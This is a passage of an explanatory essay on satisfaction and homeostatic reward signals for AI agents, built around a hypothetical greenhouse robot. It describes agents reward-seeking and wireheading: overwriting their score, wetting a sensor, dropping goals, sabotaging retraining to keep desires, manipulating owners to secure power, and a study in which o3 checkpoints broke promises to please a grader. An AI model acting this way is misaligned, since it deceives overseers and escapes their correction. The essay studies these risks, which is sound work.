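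A small bonus can also make an agent overshoot its set point. Keramati and Gutkin model very palatable food by adding a fixed amount T to the reward for eating it, whatever the animal's needs. With a squared drive and portions of size K, this has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). Their simulated agents ate past their true set point and stayed there. If the greenhouse robot got a bonus of 0.02 for each use of the hose, and each use raised the soil moisture by 0.1, it would behave as if its target were 0.1 higher.

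### Rewarding the level of satisfaction instead

A simpler design rewards the agent at every step for how satisfied it is. If satisfaction is 1 minus the squared drive, it is 0.91 after the thorough watering. A robot that stays at that level collects a total reward of 91 over the next hundred steps and 910 over the next thousand, whereas the drive-based design gives it 0.31 once. Discounting limits the level-based total, but with γ at 0.99 the limit is still 100.

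If the robot runs forever and satisfaction is its only reward, the two designs rank all plans in the same order. The discounted total under the level-based design is 1/(1 − γ) minus the discounted sum of drives, and the total under the drive-based design also falls as that sum rises.

The difference matters when the robot can also earn another reward. Suppose it earns 1 for delivering the harvest to the loading dock, and the delivery ends its run. Under the level-based design, it earns 0.91 for every step it stays in the greenhouse, so it has good reason never to deliver. Under the drive-based design, staying can earn it at most 0.40 in total.

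### Why designers reward anything except the task

The battery half of the greenhouse score is not part of the task, so rewarding it needs a justification. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) provides one by separating the designer's score from the agent's reward. Evolution favours animals that reproduce, but animals find many other things rewarding, including play and exploration.

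Their framework starts with a particular learning agent, a range of environments it might face, and a fitness function that scores its whole life. The designer tries many reward functions. The agent learns from each one in a sample of environments, and the optimal reward function is the one that produces the highest average fitness. The agent never learns directly from the fitness score.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating removed its hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The obvious choice, rewarding only the steps on which the agent was not hungry, worked very badly. The best function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only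 hungry, so it penalised thirst even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness.

Every function that beat the best thirst-blind one penalized thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Performance peaked when the penalty was 0.04, the difference between those two numbers, and fell quickly on either side. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, agents spent their time near the water and ate too little. The equal weights in the simple greenhouse score may be a similar mistake.

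A second experiment put food in closed boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared during the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so nothing it did then could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box less unpleasant than the agent's usual hungry state, so the agent learned to open boxes while they were empty. When food appeared, it began eating at once, whereas an agent rewarded only for fitness had to start learning then.

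These rewards help because the agents learn slowly and have limited lifetimes. The learning algorithm in both experiments would eventually find the best behaviour for any reward it received, so an agent with unlimited time would do best with the designer's own score.

### Rewards that depend on expectations and aspirations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the same framework to ask why people get used to good fortune and keep comparing what they have with what they want. Their agents learned from a weighted sum of three terms:

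f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

The first term is the task reward r. The second subtracts Q, the value the agent has learned to expect from the action, and the third subtracts an aspiration level ρ set by the designer. Dubey and colleagues searched over the weights, aspiration levels and learning settings, and scored each agent only on the task reward it collected. Food was worth 1, poison −1, and most other grid squares 0.

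| World (7 × 7 grid) | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Reaching the food moves the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| The food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it makes familiar places unattractive. In a small demonstration, Dubey and colleagues set the aspiration level at 0.95, so an empty square gave the agent −0.95. The agent soon assigned a negative value to each square it had visited. Unvisited squares still had their initial value of zero, so it kept moving to new ones until it found the food. An agent with only the task reward had no reason to prefer a new empty square to an old one. Singh and colleagues suspected that their simplest reward function, which could not go below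 zero, failed for a similar reason.

An agent adapts better when the food moves if it places a lower value on the food square. With γ at 0.99, an agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step comes to value the square at 100. Subtracting the aspiration level from the reward lowers that value to 5, and subtracting expectations as well lowers it to about 1. Once the food has gone, the agent that values the square at 100 takes a long time to revise its estimate and keeps waiting there.

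Comparison caused problems in a larger grid where food was harder to find. Each time the agent reached the food, it returned to the start, and it had visited the starting squares so often that their values had become very negative. It began to avoid the food to avoid going back. Adding the expectation term prevented this, because the term gives extra reward when an empty square is better than the agent expected. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life also helped.

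The agents that performed better were often less happy, if "happiness" means the number that the agent learns from. Dubey and colleagues tested this further with ten options whose average payoffs drifted constantly. The best strategy they found started with an aspiration level of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 at every step. An agent using this strategy collected 34,609 on average, compared with 32,220 for an agent that used only the task reward, but its subjective reward kept falling. When the ten options were all nearly as good as each other, comparison lowered the agents' subjective reward without improving their choices.

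An agent can be made to explore without lasting dissatisfaction. In a version with fixed payoffs, the rising-aspiration agent scored 4,796 and the task-reward agent 4,384, but a standard method that tracks uncertainty about each option scored 4,876. The comparison agents did better than that method when the payoffs changed suddenly, but the method was not designed for such changes. The simulations are therefore good evidence that dissatisfaction can help a simple learner, but weaker evidence that a capable agent needs it.

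An agent can also get a high subjective reward while failing at its task. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 gets a subjective reward of 0.1 on every empty square, and Dubey and colleagues expect that it would most likely never find the food. Their agents could not choose their own aspiration levels. An agent that could, and that aimed for a high subjective reward, could easily get one by lowering its aspiration level.

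### Feelings as a reward

Rewards of this kind can come from appraisal, the kind of check against goals that Li built into NARS, as well as from bodily needs. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland et al., 2018) surveys agents whose emotions come from homeostasis and others that use appraisal. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2008) built an appraisal system for Soar, a long-established cognitive architecture. The system rates each event on several scales, including how sudden it is, how relevant it is to the current goal, whether it helps or hinders that goal, and how much it differs from what the agent predicted. Soar combines the ratings into an intensity between 0 and 1, and a plus or minus sign shows whether the feeling is good or bad.

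In the simplest example, the agent has to press a button when a light comes on, and pressing it should turn the light off. When the light goes off, the feeling jumps to +1, then drops to zero about 50 milliseconds later, once the agent has confirmed its prediction. In a second version, the button doesn't work, so the prediction fails and the feeling goes to −1 and stays there.

Marinier and Laird later explored using these feelings as the reward in reinforcement learning. Unlike a fall in drive, this signal depends partly on surprise. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the greenhouse robot would get the full 0.31 for its hundredth successful watering if the soil was as dry as before. With Soar's appraisals, a watering that went exactly as predicted would produce only a brief good feeling. Like the expectation term in Dubey and colleagues' formula, the feeling shrinks as the agent gets used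 to success.

### A homeostatic agent from 2026

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later applied homeostatic rewards to animals' appetite for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applied them to eating over long periods. Metoyer gave them to an artificial agent with a task to finish. In one maze, the agent could see only a small area in front of it and had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, it earned rewards for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors.

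The agent learned to solve the maze in all 20 training runs when its needs grew slowly and it had no way to reset them directly. It succeeded in only 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, and in the same number when the needs grew four times as fast. In a second maze, where it had to get through a locked door to reach a ball, it succeeded in all 20 runs.

However, two of the three needs match steps required in the first maze, where the agent must pick up the key and open the door to reach the goal. When Metoyer controlled for those hand-picked rewards, the homeostatic design gave no advantage in exploration. Singh and colleagues searched thousands of reward functions to find that water and boxes were worth rewarding, whereas here the designer used prior knowledge that keys and doors mattered to choose the agent's needs.

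## Whether an agent trained on satisfaction comes to pursue it

Metoyer's maze agent earned reward for picking up keys, and it learned to do so. Nobody watching could tell whether it was pursuing the keys, pursuing the reward, or only repeating what had worked before. The answer depends on how an agent chooses its actions, and designers could build the greenhouse robot to choose them in at least three ways.

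The simplest robot has a learned policy, a function that maps sensor readings to actions. During training, the learning algorithm uses reward to calculate how far and in which direction to adjust the policy, but the policy itself doesn't have to represent the reward. If a technician deleted the code that calculates satisfaction after training, the robot would still water dry soil.

A more capable robot plans with a world model. It cannot run the real reward calculation on a situation it has only imagined, so it judges its plans by a learned value estimate, which predicts how much reward usually follows from situations like that one. The estimate depends on whatever accompanied reward in the past, such as wet soil or a full battery. This robot does pursue whatever the estimate rates highly, which may or may not include its own satisfaction.

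Finally, a robot can predict how satisfied it will be after each plan and pick the plan with the highest predicted satisfaction. The designer has written an interest in satisfaction into this robot's planner, so that interest doesn't have to come from training. What the robot will do still depends on how it makes the prediction.

### LeCun's fixed cost and learned critic

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a planner of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His agent has an "intrinsic cost" module, which computes a single number measuring the agent's discomfort at a given moment. Pain and hunger make the number high, and pleasure makes it low or negative, so it is a satisfaction variable with the sign reversed. LeCun suggests terms for low energy, dangerous heat and mechanical overload, but also for standing up, encountering new situations,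 interacting with people and seeing them happy.

The module is hard-wired. LeCun says neither learning nor anyone outside may change it, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could drift in bad directions. Another part of the agent, the configurator, can still give the terms different weights for different tasks.

Discomfort at one moment is a poor guide to a long plan, so a trainable critic estimates future discomfort. The agent stores past situations and the discomfort that followed, and training adjusts the critic until its estimates match what the fixed module later measured. LeCun thinks pain and pleasure in animals may come from something like the fixed module, while fear and elation, because they anticipate an outcome, may come from something like the critic.

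To plan, the agent estimates the current state of the world from its senses. It then proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state after each one. The fixed module and the critic score the predicted states, and the agent adjusts the actions to reduce the total cost. LeCun made all the modules differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to any action would change the total cost and use this to improve the plan gradually. When further adjustment barely lowers the cost, the agent carries out the first action, observes the world again and makes a new plan.

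Suppose the greenhouse robot's intrinsic cost is its squared drive, now 0.40. If it waters and then recharges, the predicted cost is 0.09 after the first step and zero after the second. If it recharges first, the predicted cost is 0.36 after the first step, because the soil is still dry, and 0.01 after the second, because watering leaves the battery slightly low. The robot waters first because that plan has the lower total cost. If a full watering would empty the tank, the critic might add 0.5 for the dry days ahead, and a lighter watering could then have the lowest total.

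The fixed cost module and the critic differ in how they protect against tampering. When the planner predicts a future in which the cost module is disconnected, it scores that future with the module as it is now, so dry soil still incurs a cost. Proposals to give agents utility functions over a world model rely on the same idea. The critic learns from the costs that the module reported. If the probe once fell into a cup of water and a run of low costs followed, the critic will rate "probe in cup" as a good situation, and the planner may bring it about. The fixed module can make this mistake too if the predicted state includes the probe's reading but not the soil.

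### What Byrnes found missing

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied to LeCun in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He worries less about tampering with the module than about what an agent would do to satisfy it.

An agent that avoids hunger, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to take control of its own charging. It could manipulate its owners or move to an unguarded socket. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Byrnes argues that deleting the three drives would not solve the problem, because the agent may be unable to learn without curiosity, and because even a useful goal, such as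 designing a better solar cell, leads to the same steps. Treating the agent well would not be enough either, because an agent with no drive except its own comfort might return kindness only while doing so benefited it.

LeCun's social drives are meant to make the agent care about people, but he describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes tries to fill in the details. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers then freeze it inside the intrinsic cost module. An agent with this module could get nearly perfect scores by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, since they would be nearby, blissful and thankful. Byrnes says nobody has given a strong reason to think the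 agent wouldn't do this, though he doesn't claim that it certainly would.

The frozen network has to rate scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to rate plans unlike any the agent has experienced, so both will make errors. A planner that searches for low cost is in effect searching for those errors. Byrnes imagines an agent that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own, and discovers that certain odd textures produce extremely high ratings. Freezing the network stops the agent from changing it, but the agent can still find and exploit the network's errors.

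LeCun's paper was an early sketch, and every module in it needs more work. Byrnes accepts this, but he thinks the motives should be designed first. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a capable agent kind or controllable, though he leaves open that somebody might learn how. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture to meet his objections, so it doesn't really defend the original.

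### Reward as a chisel

LeCun's agent minimises its discomfort because he designed the planner to do so. Many agents have no such planner, but training them with reward might still make them want it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He claims that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". He says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it shapes how the agent thinks.

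His example is a robot that earns reward for picking up trash. On the usual picture, the reward tells the robot how good it is to have the trash put away. Turner's alternative is that the reward strengthens whatever was going on inside the robot when it put the trash away, which was probably recognising trash, heading for it and finding the bin. A common learning rule supports this reading:

Δθ = α(G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

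θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy and Δθ for the change to them. The last factor is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in situation s. G is the total reward that followed, b is a baseline, roughly what the agent usually gets, and α sets the size of the step. Reward appears in the rule only as a multiplier. If G is above b, the agent becomes more likely to take the same action in that situation again, and if G is below b, less likely. The formula doesn't give the policy the information that reward exists. A reward the agent never collected has no effect, so a robot that has never written to its satisfaction register has had no training towards doing so.

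Turner then considers a clever trash robot that finds out about the button its trainer presses to reward it. The robot judges plans by the concerns it developed in training, which are about trash. It would have no reason to press the button itself, since doing so would pick up no trash and would only make it keener on pressing the button. A greenhouse robot that cared about plants could reason the same way about its satisfaction score.

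There is good evidence that agents can learn to pursue something other than what earned the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The features that stood out in training largely determined what the agents went on to do. This fits Turner's view, but it should worry anyone who builds a satisfaction readout into an agent, because the readout could be the feature that stands out.

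Turner's argument also depends on the algorithm. The writer Gwern Branwen replied to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In response to this exchange, *when is reward ever the optimization target* asked for proofs either way. An algorithm that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward is hard to describe as merely shaped by reward, and formal results about signal-maximising agents apply to it directly. Turner's argument is strongest for the plain policy, weaker for the robot with a learned value estimate, and has little force for LeCun's planner.

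### How wanting gets attached to things

Byrnes had already worked through that intermediate case in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). He thinks the human brain is roughly this kind of planner. On his account, an agent's desires attach to concepts in its world model, so it can only want things it has a concept of.

He pictures the learning process as a demon that edits the agent's desires. When the reward is higher than the agent expected, the demon makes whatever the agent is thinking about more desirable, and when the reward is lower, it makes it less desirable. Engineers call this credit assignment. The demon follows rules of thumb without understanding what the concepts mean or what the reward is for.

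A robot could come to want a high satisfaction score for its own sake only if it had a concept of the score and that concept was active when an unexpectedly good reward arrived. Byrnes gives some reasons why the score might get little credit for the reward. The process that assigns credit may favour thoughts that come just before the reward, whereas the score arrives with it. It may also favour simple sensory patterns over abstract ideas about one's own workings. Byrnes calls a third reason "finders keepers". A child learns early that candy predicts a certain reward. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict it too, but the candy already leads her to expect the reward. Since it doesn't surprise her, the signals get no credit, and she knows about them without craving them.

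Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, wanting more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, wanting only reward. He expects the weak drive to be much more likely, because the agent will also have assigned credit for reward to food, friends and everything else in its world model. Most people, for example, like to feel good but also care about other things.

Finders keepers protects a robot that learns about plants first and about its own score later. NARS might learn in the other order, because its feeling operators could give it a concept of its own satisfaction before it has learned much about watering. If the demon worked on NARS, that concept would be available to receive credit from the start.

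### When the score is the better predictor

Even a robot that learned about plants first may lose that protection, because its reward comes from the score and only indirectly from the soil. Suppose a successful watering brings a reward of 1, and the robot has learned to value wet soil at 1 and a high score at 0. As long as the two go together, these values don't change. But if the probe sticks, the soil gets wet while the score doesn't move, and the robot expects 1 and gets 0. If the demon corrects half of each error, the value of wet soil drops to 0.5. On the next normal watering the robot expects 0.5 and gets 1, and the demon adds 0.25 to the value of each concept, since both are active. Wet soil is now worth 0.75 and a high score 0.25. After three rounds of a fault followed by a normal watering, wet soil is worth 0.42 and a high score 0.58. If the faults continue, the score ends up with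 all of the value.

Before it encounters any faults, a capable planner could read the manual, learn how its reward is computed, and conclude that "whatever raises the signal" predicts reward better than any fact about plants. This is the most serious reply to Turner. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) adds that a pattern of thought gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training rewards. This selection favours a robot that wants the score over one that wants watered plants, because the second loses reward whenever watering the plants isn't what raises the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is natural to expect because it is a simple goal and needs no roundabout reasoning.

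Turner and Byrnes can answer that knowing what predicts reward is different from wanting it. Reading the manual changes the robot's beliefs, and its desires change only when the demon edits them. A robot that already wants watered plants might also foresee the editing and try to prevent it. Byrnes expects planners to sabotage the demon by default, because almost any desire is easier to fulfil if it lasts. Sabotage would preserve the robot's interest in the plants, but also any mistaken desire it had picked up, which its trainers could no longer correct.

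The robot could go on caring about plants if it forms its desires before it understands its training and if its score usually matches the state of the soil. If it understands its training early and the score often doesn't match the soil, it is more likely to come to care about the score instead.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Large language models are the best place to test this so far, because some of them know a lot about how companies train them. Part of that training is reinforcement learning in which a grader, usually an automatic program, scores the model's answers. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, warns against confusing reward hacking with reward-seeking. The boat that circled for points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that sees a way to cheat on a coding test but does the work properly because it expects the grader to notice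 is reward-seeking without hacking, and it behaves exactly as an honest model would.

Højmark and colleagues, from the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell such models apart. In one striking case they had seen, a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But they had picked that case by hand, and a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. They therefore define reward-seeking as how much changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour.

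To change the beliefs, the researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and textbooks. About 4,600 of these might describe graders that favour list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. Because the model might infer that users like comprehensions too, a second set of documents described users who preferred ordinary loops. Another copy of the same model was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. The measure is the difference between how often the two copies write comprehensions, and a large difference in the direction the graders prefer means the model is reward-seeking. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explains that they did not just state the preferences in the prompt because models often discount claims made there.

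They first tested the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three coding tests, it worked for two of the versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because its training had been less effective. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on unit tests. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average difference in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

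The main experiment used four checkpoints saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The team made 36 variants of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, leadership and a fictional European law. They ran the variants on 14 coding tests. As training progressed, the models sided more often with the grader, but their choices changed little when the conflict was between two other parties. The shift toward the grader was clear on the short Python tasks and weaker, with mixed evidence, on two of the other tests.

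They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and it could finish its task only by using the tool. The figures are the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
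| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had seen any documents, so most of the change came from the model becoming more honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to succeed, showed a similar pattern.

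This is strong evidence that beliefs about reward steered these checkpoints, and that their influence grew during training, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, in which the effect did not appear. Olmo may have learned different habits, but it is hard to be sure, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work and warn that a null result could mean a poor set-up.

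None of these models has a satisfaction variable or sees its reward while it works, so each has to guess what an outside grader wants. That makes the result more worrying in one way for the greenhouse robot, which can read its score directly. But a model that tries to please a grader may not care about any number. In the discussion below *Physics of RL*, the post's author points out that a model might think of reward as what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or the number in a particular memory location. Only the last of these is close to wireheading. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to get something else, such as avoiding retraining.

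Someone could adapt their method to an agent with a satisfaction score. One copy of the robot would learn from manuals that its satisfaction program scores cool soil highly while the gardeners want warm soil, and another would learn the reverse. If each copy chose the soil temperature it believed would score highly over the one the gardeners wanted, its beliefs about the score would be guiding its actions. The test would still not show whether the robot wanted the score for its own sake.

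### Why more varied training might favour the score

The o3 results raise the question of why reward-seeking spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for such questions. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the team checked it in actual training runs. They argue that developers who know which pressures make misaligned traits more common can design remedies that address the cause.

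*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and uses a toy model to show why. Suppose the greenhouse robot thinks about its score before acting in 1 of every 100 attempts, and that these attempts score 0.8 on average while the rest score 0.6. If training makes each approach more common in proportion to its average score, the odds of thinking about the score rise by a third every round. After 16 rounds, the robot does so in just over half of its attempts. But the robot also gets better at ordinary gardening. If its ordinary attempts reach 0.8 after five rounds, thinking about the score no longer has an advantage, and it stays at about 4% of attempts.

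If the robot also works in a kitchen and a warehouse, it has to learn ordinary skills again in each place, because knowing how to grow tomatoes doesn't help it stack boxes. The habit of asking what raises its score does carry over. In the post's simulations, this habit could start out rarer and still become dominant if there were enough different environments. This holds only if thinking about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about the score doesn't help the robot do it while thinking about the score, or vice versa, which the author calls "probably pretty unrealistic". If ordinary practice improved the attempts in which the robot thinks about its score, but those attempts didn't improve its ordinary skills, the author expects reward-seeking would become dominant more easily.

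The mathematics would apply equally well to an internal score and an outside grader. If anything, a satisfaction readout is the sort of thing that carries over from one setting to another, because it looks the same in the greenhouse, the kitchen and the warehouse. But van der Weij and colleagues model how common a trait becomes, so they would count a robot that checks its score at every step because the score is a useful guide to the plants the same as one that cares only about the score.

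### Butler on wanting pleasure

Psychological hedonism is the view that people do everything for the pleasure it brings them. Philosophers have long argued about it, and the English clergyman Joseph Butler made a famous case against it in sermons published in 1726. A hungry man enjoys his dinner because he wanted food, and a woman is glad of her friend's recovery because she wanted her friend to get well. If they had not wanted these things, getting them would have brought no such pleasure. The pleasure therefore depends on a desire for something other than the pleasure itself.

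Butler's argument does not apply to every pleasure. The smell of a rose can please somebody who wanted nothing, and Olds's rats had no desire for electric current before the first pulse, yet they came back for more. The philosopher Elliott Sober also found a gap in the argument. A man might want pleasure, believe that food will give him some, and want food for that reason. His desire for food does come before the pleasure of eating, as Butler says, but it arises from a desire for pleasure.

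It is hard to find out which of a person's desires rest on which others, but a robot's designer can decide this. The designer can make "My satisfaction is high" the goal from which the robot derives all its others, and Sober's story is then literally true of the robot. Butler's argument doesn't rule out such a robot. His point still applies to what the satisfaction number measures, because a number can't record how well goals are going unless there are goals.

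NARS is a good test case because it computes satisfaction by comparing what the system wants with what it believes. If its only goal were high satisfaction, and it had a fairly accurate belief about how satisfied it was, its satisfaction would depend only on that belief. With the confidence of both the goal and the belief at 0.9, the published formulas raise satisfaction from 0.2 to 0.28 at the next calculation, then to about 0.35, and onwards towards 1, while nothing in the greenhouse changes. A second goal, moist soil, would give the robot something to be dissatisfied about. Butler's argument doesn't settle whether the robot would keep that goal after noticing that it was easier to be satisfied without it.

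## Ways to raise satisfaction without improving the world

A robot that wants only to be satisfied has little reason to keep a goal that stands in its way, and dropping the goal is just one of its options. Suppose the greenhouse robot's planner picks whatever leads to the highest score. As before, the soil scores 0.4 and the battery 0.8, for a satisfaction of 0.6. The robot might compare these plans:

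| Plan | Soil score | Battery score | Satisfaction | The soil itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water the beds thoroughly | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | moist |
| Wet only the probe | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | dry |
| Reset the moisture target to the present level | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | dry |
| Overwrite the satisfaction score | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | dry |

Watering ranks last because running the pump uses charge. If carrying a cup of water to the probe used as much charge, that plan would also score 0.85. A designer could therefore discourage some shortcuts by making them use more charge, but the score doesn't penalize shortcuts in themselves.

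A robot that looked further ahead could reach 1 without tampering with its score, by watering and then recharging. It couldn't stay at 1, because the soil dries out and the battery runs down. A robot that overwrites its score gets 1 at every step until somebody interferes.

Watering still isn't the best plan when the agent is rewarded for falls in drive instead of for high satisfaction. If the squared drive is 0.40, watering earns a reward of 0.31, wetting the probe or resetting the target earns 0.36, and writing zero over the stored drive earns 0.40.

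### When satisfaction is the top goal

If the score measures how well the robot is meeting its goals, and a high score is its top goal, the measure becomes circular. The other goals matter to the robot only as ways of raising the score, and it can raise the score by changing those goals.

The robot can succeed by its own standard by changing its goals. Dropping the soil goal would leave only the battery goal and raise satisfaction from 0.6 to 0.8. Easing the soil goal until the present moisture counts as enough would raise it to 0.9 instead. The robot could also keep both goals and add eight that it already meets, such as keeping the roof on, and the average of all ten would be 0.92.

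An agent whose top goal is something other than its own satisfaction has a reason not to change that goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent will usually try to prevent changes to its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. For example, a robot whose final goal is to keep plants watered can foresee that deleting this goal would lead to dry soil, which it now rates badly. But Bostrom limits the argument to final goals and expects agents to revise their subgoals routinely. If the robot's final goal is its own satisfaction, keeping the soil moist is only a subgoal, so the robot would protect its goal of being satisfied but be willing to change the one about the plants.

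Giving up a goal is sometimes right. If the pump has broken, a robot should stop trying to water, save its charge and call a technician. But the score rises by the same amount whether the robot drops the goal because the pump is broken or because watering is inconvenient. Designers could fix the list of goals in advance, but a system like NARS has to derive and discard goals while it runs.

### When the meaning of a goal drifts

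An agent could also lose a goal without trying to. In 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was building a cognitive architecture called Novamente, worried about what would happen to its goals once it could rewrite its own program.

*Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) responds to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky wanted to give a self-modifying AI one top goal, Friendliness, which roughly means being good to humans. The AI would rewrite itself only in ways it expected to make it more friendly, so its friendliness should survive the rewriting.

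Goertzel objects that errors in the system's judgement could compound. Suppose one rewrite contains a small error that leaves the system slightly worse at telling what is friendly. The system will use this worse judgement to choose and check its next rewrite, so it may make a larger error and still see nothing wrong. Goertzel adds that the system's concept of friendliness might drift in the same way even if every rewrite succeeds.

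In his view, adding a second goal of never letting the concept change would not help much. A concept in Novamente gets its meaning from its links to a huge number of other concepts, and a major rewrite changes many of those concepts. The greenhouse robot might define a healthy plant as one with green leaves. If an upgrade to its camera software makes it classify algae on the leaves as green, the definition of "healthy" stays the same but now covers sick plants.

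It is hard to say how far this would go. If each rewrite preserved 99% of a concept and nothing corrected the losses, about 37% would remain after a hundred rewrites. But the errors need not all point in the same direction, and Yudkowsky expected that a system clever enough to rewrite itself would make very few of them. In an essay two months later, Goertzel (2002) wrote that nobody had the theory to estimate the probabilities, but that he intuitively thought they were extremely high.

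The essay also describes Novamente's goals, the simplest of which is to increase the "satisfaction" of a component called the PleasureNode. Satisfaction rises when the system creates new patterns, knows a diverse set of patterns, or preserves old ones that have proved valuable. Goertzel could not program in a concern for human happiness because a young system would have no concept of it, so he planned for human teachers to send pleasure signals when the system was around happy people. He expected rules such as "be good to humans" to drift sooner than abstract values such as creating new patterns.

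Goertzel suggested slowing the drift by keeping the system in constant contact with friendly humans, since people who talk to each other tend to keep the same meanings. He did not think this would guarantee anything. Outside correction matters even more for an agent that monitors its own satisfaction, because if its standards drift towards something easier to meet, its satisfaction rises and an alarm for low satisfaction would not go off.

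### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out formally what very capable agents would do if they could control their own inputs. Their agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

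Ring and Orseau added a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. Every observation passes through the box, which at first leaves it unchanged. At each step, the agent can send the box a program that alters the observations. The box represents any way an agent might control what reaches its senses, including the cup of water in the greenhouse.

They compared four agents that differ mainly in what gives them utility:

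| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward contained in its latest observation | sets the reward to the maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | observations that meet its goal, the sooner the better | shows itself the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | predicting its next observation correctly | shows itself a series that is easy to predict |
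| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many possible environments as it can | avoids using it constantly, because its own program cannot teach it much |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Doing without it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that honest work would earn the full 1 in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

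P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is about 67% sure of it, while one that expects 0.85 might wait until it is 87% sure. Success at the real task can delay the use of the box but cannot rule it out.

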